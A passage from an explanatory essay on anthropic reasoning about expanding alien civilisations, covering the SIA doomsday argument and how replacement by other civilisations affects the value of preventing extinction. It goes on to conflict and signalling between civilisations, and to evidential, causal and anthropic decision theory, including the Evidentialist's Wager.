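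A universal deadline has the same weakness, and Kipping's figures favour the hypothesis that small stars are barren by about 70 to 1. This comparison is too harsh on Hanson and colleagues, because Kipping's deadline could fall at a wide range of dates. Even after the update it might be as late as 310 billion years, and a deadline that late would explain little. If the deadline is close and every star has the same chance of producing a civilisation before it, about a quarter of civilisations orbit something other than a red dwarf, so it would be only a mild coincidence that we do too.

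Brewer and colleagues reach a more cautious conclusion with full indexical conditioning. If *N*_G observers ever live around Sun-like stars and *N*_M around red dwarfs, the likelihood of our evidence is:

*f*_G(13.8 billion years) × *N*_G ÷ (*N*_G + *N*_M)

Here *f*_G describes how observers around Sun-like stars are spread over time. The fraction is evidence against red dwarfs hosting a large majority of all observers, but they could still host about as many as Sun-like stars do. The formula doesn't include the dates of red-dwarf observers, so we can't infer anything from our own date about when they live unless we already think that life follows a similar timetable around both kinds of star.

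The puzzle depends on SSA or a similar assumption. If habitable red dwarfs would mean 1,000 observers around red dwarfs for every one around a Sun-like star, SSA penalises the hypothesis that red dwarfs are habitable by a factor of about 1,000. Under SIA this penalty cancels out, as in the doomsday argument, because red dwarfs make no difference to the number of observers who orbit a Sun-like star. In Center on Long-Term Risk's model, SIA still counts against habitable red dwarfs, but because they would have produced more expanding civilisations, leaving less room for us.

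### How full space is under SIA

SIA gives more weight to worlds with many civilisations at our stage, but too many expanding ones would leave nowhere for us to arise. Kipping combines these two effects in the weighting λ × e^(−*k*λ), where λ is the rate at which expanding civilisations start and *k*λ is the quantity *X* from the filling equation. The first factor comes from assuming that civilisations like ours appear in proportion to λ, and the second is the fraction of space still empty. The weighting is greatest when *k*λ = 1, when 1 − e^(−1), or 63%, of space is full.

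This is a peak, not a forecast. Olson's full calculation starts with a prior for the rate spread evenly over orders of magnitude. The prior cancels the first factor, leaving a probability density of e^(−*X*), so the filled fraction is equally likely to be anything from 0 to 100%. The chance that it lies between 1% and 99% rises from about 13% on the prior alone to 98%, so a partly filled universe no longer looks like a coincidence.

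Olson also derives the chance that at least one expanding civilisation is visible from Earth. This chance is 1 − *v*³, where *v* is the expansion speed as a fraction of light speed, so it is 88% at half of light speed and 27% at nine-tenths. Finding none after a complete search would cut the average filled fraction from 50% to about 11% at half of light speed, but only to 42% at nine-tenths. Existing surveys are far from complete, so the real change is smaller.

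Kipping adds that under SIA we should expect a crowded sky unless something stops civilisations from accumulating, so its supporters need some process that suppresses observers. Expanding civilisations would do this, but Kipping accepts that other processes might too. Supporters of SSA don't need such a process, because even a universe that is 99.9% full has some empty places, and observers like us could only be in those.

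### The SIA doomsday argument

Kipping's weighting ties the number of civilisations like ours to the number that expand. Olson and Ord (2021), in *Implications of a search for intergalactic civilizations*, separate the two by introducing *q*, the share of civilisations at our stage that go on to expand. With a wide enough prior for how common such civilisations are, SIA changes the priors for *q* and for the speed *v* as follows:

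P(*q*) → P(*q*) ÷ *q*  and  P(*v*) → P(*v*) ÷ *v*³

both rescaled so that the probabilities add up to 1. The emptiness around us limits how many civilisations can have expanded, and how fast. If few of them expand, or if they expand slowly, many more civilisations like ours can fit within that limit.

Suppose you initially think it equally likely that 50% or 0.5% of civilisations expand. Under SIA, the lower figure is 100 times as likely as the higher one, so you should be 99% confident in it. This is the *SIA doomsday argument*, which Katja Grace put forward in 2010. Hanson calls the obstacles between lifeless matter and an expanding civilisation the *great filter*, and Grace concludes that much of it lies ahead of us. SIA defeats the original doomsday argument, which is based on our birth rank, but leads to another based on the empty sky.

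The Center on Long-Term Risk's model shows the same effect. The world with the highest likelihood, out of a million simulated, has about 7,000 expanding civilisations per observable universe. Only 2.5% of civilisations in that world expand, so there are about 280,000 in total. A region the size of the reachable universe would contain about 12,600 civilisations, about 300 of them expanding. In that world, we would almost certainly not be the first to arise in our region or the first to expand there. If we did expand, we could still expect to get about 0.1% of what lies within our future reach, including at least 100,000 galaxies.

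The 2.5% is not a good estimate of our own chances, because it comes from a single simulated world and the prior ruled out anything below 1%. The broader argument also has several weak points.

The size of the update depends partly on one's prior for how common civilisations are. SIA can favour a low *q* only if that prior allows for civilisations common enough to make up for it. Olson and Ord calculate how common they would have to be for values of *q* down to 1 in 10,000 and speeds down to a tenth of light speed. Their condition amounts to a prior that allows for well over one civilisation per 30 galaxies every billion years. Someone confident that intelligent life is much rarer should make a smaller update.

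A low *q* could also mean that civilisations decide not to expand, or find that they can't, rather than that they go extinct. If they expand quietly and leave living planets alone, many new civilisations could still arise even if *q* were high, and we could infer little about *q* from our surroundings.

The argument can also fail if some observers with our evidence are simulated. The Center on Long-Term Risk considers expanding civilisations that each run a fixed number of simulations of their own past. If most observers like us live in these simulations, the number of such observers is proportional to *q* times the number of civilisations at our stage. The extra factor of *q* cancels the division by *q*, leaving the prior unchanged. Anthropic decision theory introduces a similar factor for people who care most about what expanding civilisations do. The cancellation is only as credible as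 the assumption about simulations, but it shows that the result depends heavily on which observers count as being in our situation.

Later evidence could reverse both updates. If humanity develops the means to expand and survives, *q* should move back up. For speed, suppose that expansion at a tenth of light speed and at nine-tenths start out equally likely. SIA favours the slower speed by 729 to 1, which Olson and Ord regard as a testable prediction about spacecraft. But slow expansion is much easier to see, so a complete search that found nobody would favour the faster speed by 729 to 1, making the odds even again. The prediction is therefore a good test of SIA only while searches remain incomplete.

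### Answers by rule

| Rule | Main assumptions | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| SSA | Only Crowded and Sparse are possible, and half of earlier civilisations would be noticeable | 91% chance that we were first to arise in our region |
| SIA | The same | 80% chance that we were first to arise in our region |
| SSA, as applied by Hanson and colleagues | Many hard steps, and long-lived planets are habitable | Not first: others already control 40% to 50% of space |
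| SSA, as applied by Center on Long-Term Risk | Balanced prior, which makes long-lived habitable planets doubtful | 85% chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
| SSA, as applied by Center on Long-Term Risk | Some planets stay habitable for at least 30 billion years | 40% to 59% chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
| SIA, as applied by Center on Long-Term Risk | Any of the three priors | Under 0.1% chance that we are alone in the observable universe |
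| SIA, as applied by Olson | Visible expansion at half of light speed, and a complete search that finds nobody | About 11% of space already filled, on average |

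## Deciding when other civilisations will share the reachable universe

If several expanding civilisations arise within reach, others would eventually settle part of our share of the galaxies after human extinction. The loss from extinction would then depend on how much they settled and what they did with it. The calculations below count only causal effects on galaxies that we or others could reach.

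### What replacement does to the loss

Finnveden (2019), in *Quantifying anthropic effects on the Fermi paradox*, writes the expected value of a civilisation from Earth as:

*s* × *p* × (*v* − *q* × *a*)

Here *s* is the volume we would settle, *p* is the probability that life from Earth survives long enough to settle it, and *v* is the value of our using one unit of volume. If we vanish, other civilisations would take a fraction *q* of *s*, and *a* is the value of their using one unit. The loss compared with our surviving is then *s* × (*v* − *q* × *a*).

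Suppose that if we did not settle our share, others would take 60% of it, and that their use of it is worth half as much as ours. The loss is then 1 − 0.6 × 0.5, or 70%, of the naive estimate, which counts everything we would have settled as lost.

People also often inflate the naive figure by counting the whole reachable universe as ours. Finnveden simulated civilisations that spread at 80% of light speed and keep whatever they reach first, then averaged the results using SIA. Probes from Earth were first to only 5% of the reachable universe. If Earth had sent none, other civilisations would eventually have settled 64% of that 5%, and the rest would have stayed empty. With different parameters, the 64% ranged from about 50% to 80%.

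| Value of others' use of space | Loss if we vanish, relative to the naive figure (*q* = 0.64) |
|---|---|
| Worthless | 100% |
| Half as good as ours | 68% |
| As good as ours | 36% |
| As harmful as ours is good | 164% |

Stars burn fuel over time, so a civilisation that arrives a billion years later than we would have gets less out of the same galaxy, and *a* should allow for that. The replacement might also come from Earth, which will stay habitable for roughly another billion years. Complex cells and animals already exist here, so they would not have to evolve again before another intelligent species could appear.

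### The effect of the anthropic rule

The 64% depends on SIA. Under SSA, Center on Long-Term Risk's 85% chance that we are alone changes the result more than one might expect, because worlds where we are alone have about twenty times as much at stake and therefore dominate the average. In those worlds we can settle everything our probes can reach, while we might get only a twentieth of that if we share it with other civilisations.

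With an 85% chance of being alone, and Finnveden's figures for the other 15%, our expected share is 0.85 + 0.15 × 0.05, or about 0.86 of what we could reach. Others would have taken 0.15 × 0.05 × 0.64, or about 0.005, which is less than 1% of our expected share, so replacement hardly reduces the loss. Even at a 50% chance of being alone, the proportion is only about 3%.

For someone who counts only causal effects, then, replacement matters a great deal under SIA and very little under SSA. The argument that extinction would waste everything within reach may be sound under SSA, and the argument that we must hurry because rivals are coming may be sound under SIA, but nobody should accept both without saying how much credence they give each rule. Someone who gives the two rules equal credence and averages the stakes finds that others would replace only about 4% of our expected share.

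Reducing Suffering's *Ranking explanations of the Fermi paradox* makes a similar point about the hypothesis that life or intelligence rarely evolves. The more plausible anthropic views count against it, but it may still deserve a lot of weight in decisions because we could do so much if it were true.

### Survival or a better future

Suppose one project would raise our chance of survival from 80% to 81%, and another would raise *v*, the value of what we do with our share, by 1.25%. If nobody else exists, the two are equally good. If *q* is 0.6 and others' use of our share would be worth half as much as ours, the first project keeps 70% of its value. The second keeps all of its value, because improving our use of our share adds the same amount whatever others would have done with it.

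Finnveden also concludes that replacement weakens the case for work against nuclear war and engineered pandemics, relative to work on AI alignment or on spreading good values. It weakens the case for alignment less because an AI that did not share human values would probably expand too, and would keep other civilisations out just as we would.

| What comes from Earth | Value per unit of our share |
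|---|---|
| A civilisation that uses space well | 1 |
| Nothing | 0.3 |
| An expanding AI whose use of space is worthless | 0 |

On these figures, an AI that destroyed humanity and then stayed at home would be less bad than one that destroyed humanity and expanded.

A 2025 series of posts on spacefaring civilisations takes this further. *Updating the importance of reducing the chance of a misaligned AI becoming space-faring upwards* multiplies an estimate that others would recover 84% of our share by a guess that their use would be 90% as valuable as ours. The product is about 75%, so work to prevent extinction loses three-quarters of its value. In the most optimistic of its scenarios, AI has a 50% chance of being aligned, an aligned civilisation always spreads, and a misaligned AI spreads half the time. Each unit of probability added to Earth's spreading at all is then worth 0.17 instead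 of 0.67. Stopping a misaligned AI from spreading, which had no value before, is worth 0.5. (These figures leave out an adjustment for how hard each probability is to shift.)

The 84%, however, comes from an approach in which one also decides for one's exact copies elsewhere. Someone who counts only causal effects can't use that figure, and would get a similar one only by accepting SIA. I take the direction of the change seriously, but I wouldn't rely on the 75% figure.

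### The cost of delay

According to Center on Long-Term Risk, Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates that delaying the settlement of space loses at least 10¹⁴ human lives per second, because stars burn out whether or not anyone uses them. That loss is a tiny fraction of a huge total. In a million years, a star like the Sun burns about 0.01% of its fuel, and the expansion of space, at three galaxies a year, would put about 0.015% of the reachable galaxies out of range.

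If we have rivals, delaying expansion also loses us territory. Suppose that our nearest neighbours are 2 billion light years away on every side, start expanding when we do, and spread at the same speed as us, 80% of light speed. Ignoring cosmic expansion, each civilisation gets a region about a billion light years in radius, containing about a million galaxies. If we start a million years late, our borders are about 400,000 light years closer to home and we lose roughly 0.12% of our volume. Our neighbours get that volume, so if their use of it is worth half as much as ours, the net loss is 0.06%. Including the fuel burnt during the delay, the total loss is 0.07%.

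On the earlier assumptions, reducing the risk of extinction by one percentage point is worth 0.7% of the naive figure, so it would justify a delay of about ten million years. If other civilisations' use of space had no value, delay and extinction would both lose more, and the justified delay would be about eight million years. Rivals therefore make the loss from delay several times larger, but it remains small. The exception would be if a rival's front were already close, since the fraction lost is inversely proportional to the distance between neighbours.

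Center on Long-Term Risk adds that if other civilisations share our values, they may put the galaxies to good use even if no civilisation from Earth ever expands. It notes that this is not reassuring under SSA, which implies that probably nobody else can reach most of those galaxies.

### Speed and selection

Travelling slowly loses a civilisation much more volume than starting late does, so one that wants to be careful should do its thinking before it launches. If our front moved at half of light speed and our neighbours' at 80%, the borders would lie about 38% of the way to them instead of half-way, and we would get less than half the volume we would at equal speeds.

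Competition may leave little room for such choices. Hanson (1998), in *Burning the Cosmic Commons*, considers a wave of colonists with no enforceable property rights in the places ahead of them. Only those who keep up the highest sustainable average speed stay near the leading edge, so selection eventually determines how colonists at the frontier behave, whatever the first colonists wanted. They might use up most of the resources they pass just to go faster.

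This argument depends on many generations of colonists, each with a chance to vary. Error-free copying would leave little variation for selection to act on. *Space races* points out that Hanson's colonists travel short distances, whereas direct launches between galaxies involve few generations and use limited resources, although competition within a civilisation might still change its strategy.

Patient civilisations can also imitate aggressive ones by spreading as fast as possible and pursuing what they value only when they can spread no further. The extra instructions would add almost nothing to a probe's mass. If they slowed it by one part in a billion, it would be 10 light years behind after a journey of 10 billion light years, which is far less than the distance between galaxies. Even that delay would eventually be decisive in an endless space, but the reachable universe is finite. No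 civilisation has a reason to burn up the last galaxies it reaches for the sake of speed.

Selection between civilisations therefore looks weak, except against those that don't want to expand or that insist on travelling slowly. Selection within a civilisation could be much stronger, because rival groups start close together rather than billions of light years apart. If two groups launch from the same solar system at the same speed, a head start of a single day would get one of them to every galaxy first. Hanson (2008), in *Rapacious Hardscrapple Frontier*, accordingly treats the outcome as depending on how strongly our descendants coordinate during a crucial era. If they can agree on who launches and with what instructions, they lose little by waiting; otherwise, cautious groups may lose the galaxies to those that launch earlier.

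### Whether distant values converge

It is a mistake to set *a* to zero because aliens are strange, or to set it equal to *v* because we know nothing about them. Finnveden gives one reason to expect the two to differ. If there are no moral facts for everyone to discover, a person's values are more likely to match those of other humans than those of aliens. Values might still converge somewhat, since all expanding civilisations have to solve similar problems.

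The 2025 series guesses that other civilisations would produce 95% to 99% as much value per unit of resources as ours. It argues that estimates of long-run value are so uncertain that any expected differences between civilisations become small, and that nothing we know about humanity suggests it is very unusual. This is reasonable for someone who judges impartially and is equally ignorant about both futures. But our ignorance isn't quite symmetrical, because people can still influence what civilisation from Earth will value, but not what a civilisation a billion light years away will value.

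The loss from our extinction also depends on how narrow a range of values counts as good. Suppose other civilisations have a 10% chance of converging on what we care about, and their use of space is worthless if they don't. Then *a* is 0.1*v*, and with *q* at 0.64 the loss is 94% of the naive figure. It is close to 36% only if we are almost sure of convergence.

Selection gives less guidance than it seems to. If it favours ruthless expanders, it lowers both *a* and *v*, because a civilisation from Earth that spreads across millions of galaxies will have come through the same kind of selection. *The (short) case for predicting what Aliens value* treats this link as a reason to study alien values, since we might also learn about our own successors.

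### When expansion mainly brings suffering

For people who mainly want to prevent suffering, *v* may be negative. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Risks of Astronomical Future Suffering* gives a probability of about 70% that settling space would increase suffering overall. The estimate excludes happiness and possible compromises between people with different values.

If others would cause as much suffering per unit of space as we would, human expansion adds suffering only where space would otherwise have stayed empty. With *q* at 0.64, the harm is 36% of the naive figure, but it is still harm. Expansion from Earth would reduce total suffering only if others were more than 1/0.64, or about 1.6, times as bad as we are. (Finnveden gives the threshold as 1.4, which corresponds to a *q* of about 0.7.)

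The sign therefore depends on whether humans would do better than the average civilisation, and nobody knows how to make that comparison. Humans might do better because many of them already object to cruelty. But if expansion selects against scruples, the descendants who expand may not share that objection. If SSA is right and we are probably alone, *q* is close to zero and there is almost nobody worse for us to displace.

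### Meetings at the border

We have assumed so far that the first civilisation to reach a territory keeps it. Hanson makes the same assumption in his model of expanding civilisations. In the simulations that the video channel Rational Animations describes, civilisations stop growing when they meet, and the model does not cover what they do next.

Finnveden estimates that other civilisations would already hold 95% of the reachable universe when we arrived, and would eventually reach 64% of the 5% that we settled first. A good deal therefore depends on what they do. Our expansion would also cause about 1.7% of the reachable universe to be visited by two or more civilisations instead of one.

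Distance favours defenders. A fleet crossing 2.5 million light years, about the distance to the Andromeda galaxy, at 80% of light speed would arrive more than 600,000 years after the light from its launch. The defenders would have that long to prepare, with a galaxy's worth of material. Finnveden cites a suggestion by Anders Sandberg that they might also be able to destroy everything of value before losing it, which would remove the incentive to attack. Destruction is easier than conquest, though, because one kilogram at 80% of light speed carries as much energy as a 14-megaton bomb, and a planet can't move out of the way. An attacker might therefore be able to eliminate a threat even if it couldn't capture the territory.

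Finnveden reports that Torres, a philosopher, expects most civilisations to attack their neighbours out of fear of being attacked first. Writing in Nautilus, Torres draws on evolutionary biology and international relations theory to argue that settling space could make the annihilation of humanity more likely, even if there are no aliens. *Space colonization remains the only long-term option for humanity* replies that this picture of a war of all against all is largely unpersuasive, but agrees that any strategy for space should consider the risk of vast suffering. Torres has a point about trust, since news from a neighbour a million light years away would be a million years old when it arrived, so neither side could check that the other was still keeping an agreement. But the same distance would make it very hard to destroy everything at once in a surprise attack, and survivors could retaliate.

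A Center on Long-Term Risk report uses a toy model in which civilisations either all keep their own territory or all fight for everything, each with a chance of winning proportional to its volume. The winner gets only the volume it could have reached alone. In one of the report's simulated worlds, a civilisation from Earth would hold 31% of its future reach in peace and at most about 63% if alone. If space is full, war gives it a 31% chance of 63%, or about 20% on average. War therefore reduces its expected territory by about a third, even though the fighting in this model destroys nothing.

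Trade could work in the other direction. Finnveden doubts that exchanging resources with other civilisations would make our future much larger, but sees more promise in paying them to change what they do. For example, a civilisation that experiments on minds without regard for their suffering might accept payment to use something like an anaesthetic. The Center on Long-Term Risk models a civilisation that wants to raise average welfare and spends resources on such deals. In one version, 37% of the space that others control offers deals worth more than the resources spent on them, and 14% offers deals worth at least twice those resources. These percentages follow from an assumed curve, so they are illustrations rather than forecasts.

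Any meeting with another civilisation is probably hundreds of millions of years away. The Center on Long-Term Risk thinks it could still matter for decisions made this century, because humanity may hand control of the future to AI systems whose values and commitments never change. The people who design those systems could make them less prone to conflict.

### Keeping quiet or signalling

A signal from us will not bring a civilisation here any sooner if it is already expanding as fast as it can in every direction. Signalling is therefore riskiest when a neighbour is fairly close and has not expanded, since it could change its plans. It might also respond well, and an early message would let us establish a reputation or propose terms long before any meeting. But we can send a signal later and can't take one back, so there is a good case for waiting until we know more about who might be listening.

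Even listening is risky, because someone could design a message to harm whoever decodes it. Center on Long-Term Risk quotes an admittedly rough estimate of a 0.1% to 0.2% chance that the search for alien intelligence will directly cause human extinction within 1,000 years. Under its own model, new contact in that period is very unlikely. In the simulated world that best fits our evidence, light from an expanding civilisation has about a one in twenty million chance of first reaching us in the next century. Any danger is more likely to come from a civilisation whose light is already reaching us but which nobody has noticed.

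Staying hidden also becomes harder as a civilisation grows, because neighbours could see any large structures long before our descendants arrived. We could keep the option of hiding only by expanding inconspicuously.

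## Deciding when many others decide alike

The last section covered only what our choices could cause. In a large world, our choices may also matter as evidence of what distant agents will choose, even though we cannot affect those agents.

Philosophers disagree about whether the evidence our own decision gives us about other people's decisions should influence what we choose. The dispute seldom matters on Earth, where people's past behaviour is usually better evidence of what they will do. Oesterheld (2017) argues in *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* that it matters in practice if the world is large, because such a world contains a huge number of agents who reason as we do and whom we will never be able to observe.

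### A game for twenty players

Oesterheld starts from a thought experiment by the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter. Twenty people receive the same letter and must each decide, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. A player who cooperates gives each of the other 19 players $2, while a player who defects gets $5. The players care only about their own winnings, and the letter tells them that they all think alike about problems of this kind.

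| Your choice | Payoff if the others all cooperate | Payoff if the others all defect |
|---|---|---|
| Cooperate | $38 | $0 |
| Defect | $43 | $5 |

Whatever the others do, you get $5 more by defecting. But if everyone defects for that reason, each player gets $5 instead of the $38 they would get if everyone cooperated. Hofstadter concluded that players who know they reason alike should cooperate, since they will probably all reach the same conclusion. He called this *superrationality*, where "super" refers to reasoning about the whole group, not to unusual cleverness.

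Cooperating can be worthwhile even if the players are not exact copies. In *When does EDT seek evidence about correlations?*, Finnveden measures the link between two agents by *d*, the probability that the other agent cooperates if you cooperate minus the probability that it cooperates if you defect. In Hofstadter's game, cooperating costs $5 and brings an expected $2 × *d* from each of the other 19 players, or $38*d* in total. It is therefore worthwhile when *d* is above 5/38, or about 13%. With 20 million players, a *d* of about one in eight million would be enough.

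Knowing more about the others can reduce *d*. Finnveden imagines people in a circle who can each pay $1 to send $10 to the neighbour on their right, but who first learn whether that neighbour paid. Your choice is still evidence about the neighbour on your left, but it is almost no evidence about the one on your right, because you already know what they did. We can never learn what civilisations beyond all contact chose, so our correlation with them cannot be weakened in this way.

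### What the decision theories advise

*Causal decision theory* (CDT) tells you to choose the act whose effects are best. *Evidential decision theory* (EDT) tells you to choose the act that would be the best news. Both multiply the value of each outcome, V(O), by a probability and add up the results, but they use different probabilities:

CDT: value of act A = sum of P(if I did A, O would happen) × V(O)

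EDT: value of act A = sum of P(O | A) × V(O)

In the donation game, defecting is the better choice under CDT. Your choice has no effect on the other players, so the probability that they cooperate is the same in both calculations, and defecting has an expected payoff $5 higher. Under EDT, cooperating is the better choice if *d* is above 13%.

*Functional decision theory* proposes that you pick the output that would have the best results if your decision procedure produced it. Exact copies of you run the same procedure, so if it outputs "cooperate", they all cooperate. But the theory has no settled formal statement, so it is unclear how far this extends to agents who are only similar to you.

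Critics of EDT point to cases where an act would be good news but there seems to be no reason to do it. Suppose smoking is harmless, but a medical condition causes both cancer and a desire to smoke. Refusing a cigarette would be evidence that you don't have the condition, but it wouldn't improve your health. Defenders of EDT reply that you can already feel whether you want to smoke, and once you know that, your decision tells you nothing more about the condition. The same reply limits what we can learn about distant agents. If we could already infer their choice from inclinations we share with them, our own final decision would add no evidence, so it can be informative only if the outcome of the reasoning is still open.

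CDT has awkward cases too. In one from the philosopher Arif Ahmed, you must take one of two bets on the proposition that the past state of the world has caused you to take Bet 2. Bet 1 wins $10 if the proposition is true and loses $1 if it is false. Bet 2 wins $1 if it is true and loses $10 if it is false. CDT seems to recommend Bet 1, which is $9 better either way. But taking Bet 1 makes it practically certain that the proposition is false and that you will lose $1, whereas if you take Bet 2 you can expect to win $1. Some causal theorists amend the theory to deal with this case, and others question whether it is a real decision.

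### Choosing a policy without choosing a probability

The same idea lets you act without settling the dispute between SSA and SIA. Under *anthropic decision theory* (ADT), which Armstrong (2011) sets out in *Anthropic decision theory for self-locating beliefs*, you choose the policy that would be best for everyone in your situation to follow. You compare policies using only the probabilities that someone outside the world would assign, so you don't need to work out how probable a hypothesis is given that you exist.

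Suppose a machine tosses a fair coin and creates one person if it lands heads, or two people in identical rooms if it lands tails. Each person can buy a coupon that pays £1 if the coin landed tails. If the coupon's price is £*x*, a policy of buying changes everyone's total winnings by a gain of 2 × (1 − *x*) on tails or a loss of *x* on heads, so people who care about the total should buy at any price below £2/3. Average winnings rise by 1 − *x* on tails or fall by *x* on heads, so people who care about the average should buy at any price below £1/2. The first group bets as if it had adopted SIA, which gives tails a probability of 2/3, and the second as if it had adopted SSA, which gives tails a probability of 1/2.

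In a world of 10¹² regions, *Crowded* implies 10¹² civilisations and *Sparse* implies 10⁶. The two have equal priors. Every civilisation can give up *x* units of welfare for a ticket that returns 1 unit if *Crowded* is true, and all of them decide alike.

| What the civilisations care about | Gain if Crowded is true | Loss if Sparse is true | Highest price worth paying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Total welfare | 10¹² × (1 − *x*) | 10⁶ × *x* | 0.999999 |
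| Average welfare of civilisations | 1 − *x* | *x* | 0.5 |
| Average welfare, including 10²⁰ others who exist either way | 10¹² × (1 − *x*) ÷ (10²⁰ + 10¹²) | 10⁶ × *x* ÷ (10²⁰ + 10⁶) | 0.999999 |

People who value total welfare accept odds of a million to 1 on Crowded, as SIA recommends, while those who value average welfare accept only even odds, as SSA recommends. SSA's difficulty with reference classes also has a counterpart here. As the last row shows, people who value average welfare bet almost exactly like those who value total welfare if the average includes a large enough outside population.

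For selfish agents, the highest price worth paying in the coin example depends on whom they count as themselves. If you care only about your own body and are indifferent to worlds where it never exists, that price is £2/3, because there was only a 50% chance that a lone person created on heads would be you, which halves your expected loss from heads. If you would regard any lone person with your psychology as yourself, the highest price is £1/2.

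Armstrong justifies this approach partly by what an agent would commit to beforehand. Someone who knew that the machine might copy them would want their copies to follow the best policy. No planner existed before the first civilisations, so Armstrong adds the principle that a problem's origin doesn't matter. If two groups face the same choices, probabilities and consequences, they should decide alike, whether or not anyone planned for them. The results for selfish agents also need a principle that treats decisions that are bound to match as a single choice. Armstrong accepts that a causal decision theorist could object to this last principle.

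Agents who differ slightly can still act together if they share what Armstrong calls a *self-confirming linking*, a belief about how their decisions are related that comes true if they all hold it. Suppose each buyer has a 50% chance of liking the coupon's colour, which would make it worth 5p more to them. Their tastes could make a difference only at prices between 66.7p and 71.7p, so they can safely believe that they will all choose alike at any price outside that range. ADT doesn't determine how agents should divide the gains when they want different things, which Armstrong leaves to a separate theory of bargaining.

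ADT also makes some earlier puzzles less strange. If the presumptuous philosopher values total welfare, it makes sense to bet at enormous odds on the more populous theory, because vast numbers of philosophers will win the same bet if that theory is true. Armstrong says a selfish philosopher would accept only even odds, though by Armstrong's own analysis this holds only for psychological selfishness.

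For the doomsday argument, suppose humanity has a 50% chance of surviving and reaching a total of 200 trillion people, and otherwise stops at 200 billion. You can choose between £1 if humanity survives and £1 if an unrelated coin lands heads. Someone who values average welfare should regard the coin bet as about 500 times as good, because £1 raises the average much more in a small population. They would choose as if they expected doom, although they need not think it any more likely than the physical evidence suggests.

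It is an error to combine SIA with a policy that also counts everyone who decides alike. In the coin example, this counts the second person twice, once in the probability and again in the payoff, so any price below 80p seems worth paying. At 75p, the group would lose an average of 12.5p per toss. With Crowded and Sparse, the same error turns odds of a million to 1 into a trillion to 1. EDT with SSA and CDT with SIA both avoid this error, and Armstrong notes that they generally lead to the same acts.

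ADT therefore moves most of the dispute into ethics instead of resolving it. People who know that they value total welfare can act without deciding between SSA and SIA. But people who were torn between those rules may be just as torn between total and average welfare, or unsure whose welfare an average should include. ADT also doesn't answer the factual question of whether we have neighbours. Armstrong responds that probability may be the wrong tool for that question. If the coin toss were repeated many times, about two-thirds of the people created would be in tails worlds, but only about half of the tosses would land tails, and the concept of probability doesn't determine whether to count people or tosses.

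### The Evidentialist's Wager

MacAskill, Vallinder and colleagues (2021) argue in *The Evidentialist's Wager* that even altruists who think CDT is probably right should usually follow EDT, and so take correlated agents into account. They reason that one should hedge between decision theories, and that in a large world much more is at stake if EDT is right.

Suppose that cooperating costs 10 units of value here. If you cooperate, each of *N* correlated agents also cooperates and produces 1 unit that you value, and if you don't, none of them does. Under CDT, cooperating is worth −10, because you have no effect on the others. Under EDT, it is worth *N* − 10. With 99% credence in CDT and 1% in EDT, the expected value is:

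0.99 × (−10) + 0.01 × (*N* − 10) = 0.01*N* − 10

Cooperating is therefore better once *N* exceeds 1,000. If the correlation is weaker, more agents are necessary.

| Credence in EDT | Agents needed if all decide as you do | Agents needed if *d* is 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10,000 |
| 1% | 1,000 | 100,000 |
| One in a million | 10 million | 1 billion |

Whether there are enough such agents depends on how large and how populated the world is. If one civilisation in a million contains an agent correlated with you, a world of 10¹² regions has about a million such agents under Crowded but about one under Sparse. With 1% credence in EDT, the wager succeeds under Crowded and fails under Sparse. Someone who gives Crowded a 10% chance, and expects no such agents otherwise, would need Crowded to supply ten times as many agents as the table shows.

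The main example MacAskill and colleagues use is a version of *Newcomb's problem*. Box A contains one dose of a life-saving drug. Box B contains ten doses if a 99% reliable predictor expected you to take only that box, and is empty otherwise. Under CDT, taking both boxes is better by one life. Under EDT, taking only Box B is better by 8.8 lives, since it can be expected to save 9.9 people instead of 1.1. With 1% credence in EDT, that difference is too small to favour taking only Box B. But they calculate that it would be large enough if there were 1,025 other agents in similar situations, even if your choice raised the chance of each one taking a single box by only one percentage point.

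### Reasons to hedge

Hedging has some intuitive support. If Box A contained a stick of gum and Box B might contain a million doses, taking both boxes would seem reckless even to many people who favour CDT. MacAskill and colleagues also imagine a book from the distant future that settles which decision theory is correct. Paying $5 to read it before choosing between the boxes seems sensible, yet it would always be a mistake if you ought simply to do whatever the correct theory recommends, because each theory implies that you should keep the $5 and choose accordingly without reading the book.

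These examples show that uncertainty about decision theory should make some difference to what we do, but the wager requires more than that. There is also a regress, because if we are unsure which decision theory is right, we should also be unsure how to act under that uncertainty, and so on without end. On one rival view, we should just follow the theory we find most credible. MacAskill and colleagues don't claim to have refuted this view, and they treat whether to hedge as an open question.

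### Comparing the stakes

Hedging between CDT and EDT requires comparing a gain under one theory with a loss under the other. Such comparisons are very hard for moral theories that disagree about what is valuable. They are easier here because CDT and EDT disagree only about which probabilities to use. MacAskill and colleagues therefore give every outcome the same value under both.

This may seem to bias the comparison in favour of EDT. Similarly, if we compared total and average utilitarianism by assuming that they agree about a world with one person, total utilitarianism would have higher stakes in every larger world. MacAskill and colleagues reply that correlations can also lower the stakes under EDT. Suppose you have an evil twin who always chooses as you do and whose donations cancel half the good that yours do. If the choice is worth $10,000 under CDT, it is worth $4,800 under EDT, compared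 with $9,600 without the twin.

This is a good defence of the method, since the method doesn't guarantee that EDT will have the higher stakes. It will be less reassuring to someone who objects that distant agents nearly always outweigh everything here, because in a large world they usually do, and cases like the evil twin are rare.

### Agents who choose the opposite

Some distant agents might tend to defect when you cooperate. In the worked example with 1% credence in EDT, agents who match you must then outnumber those who do the opposite by at least 1,000, assuming the correlations are equally strong. Among a billion correlated agents, a split of 50.0001% to 49.9999% would give a margin of 2,000.

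MacAskill and colleagues expect more agents to match your choice than to oppose it, unless you have a special reason to think you are unusual. It is easy to see why similar reasoning would lead to similar choices, and much harder to see why it would reliably lead to opposite ones. Agents who reason quite differently from you are more likely to be uncorrelated with you, in which case they don't affect the calculation. If opposing agents outnumbered matching ones, EDT would recommend defecting in the worked example, and that recommendation would still depend on distant agents.

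A more serious worry is that agents who make the same choice as you may not produce anything you value. If half of them each do 1 unit of good by cooperating and the other half each do 1 unit of harm, you gain nothing from the correlation. The wager therefore works only if you have some reason to think that correlated agents do more good than harm by your standards.

### Wagers on tiny probabilities

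The wager would still succeed if you gave EDT a one-in-a-billion chance of being right, as long as there were more than 10 billion correlated agents. You would then be almost certain that you were giving up 10 units for nothing. This resembles *Pascal's mugging*, in which a stranger promises a reward so large that even a tiny chance of it seems to justify handing over your wallet.

The objection is good against a wager on a one-in-a-billion chance, but weak when the chance is 1% or 10%, since people insure against risks smaller than 1%. More philosophers favour CDT than EDT, but informed people defend both, so near-certainty in CDT would be hard to justify.

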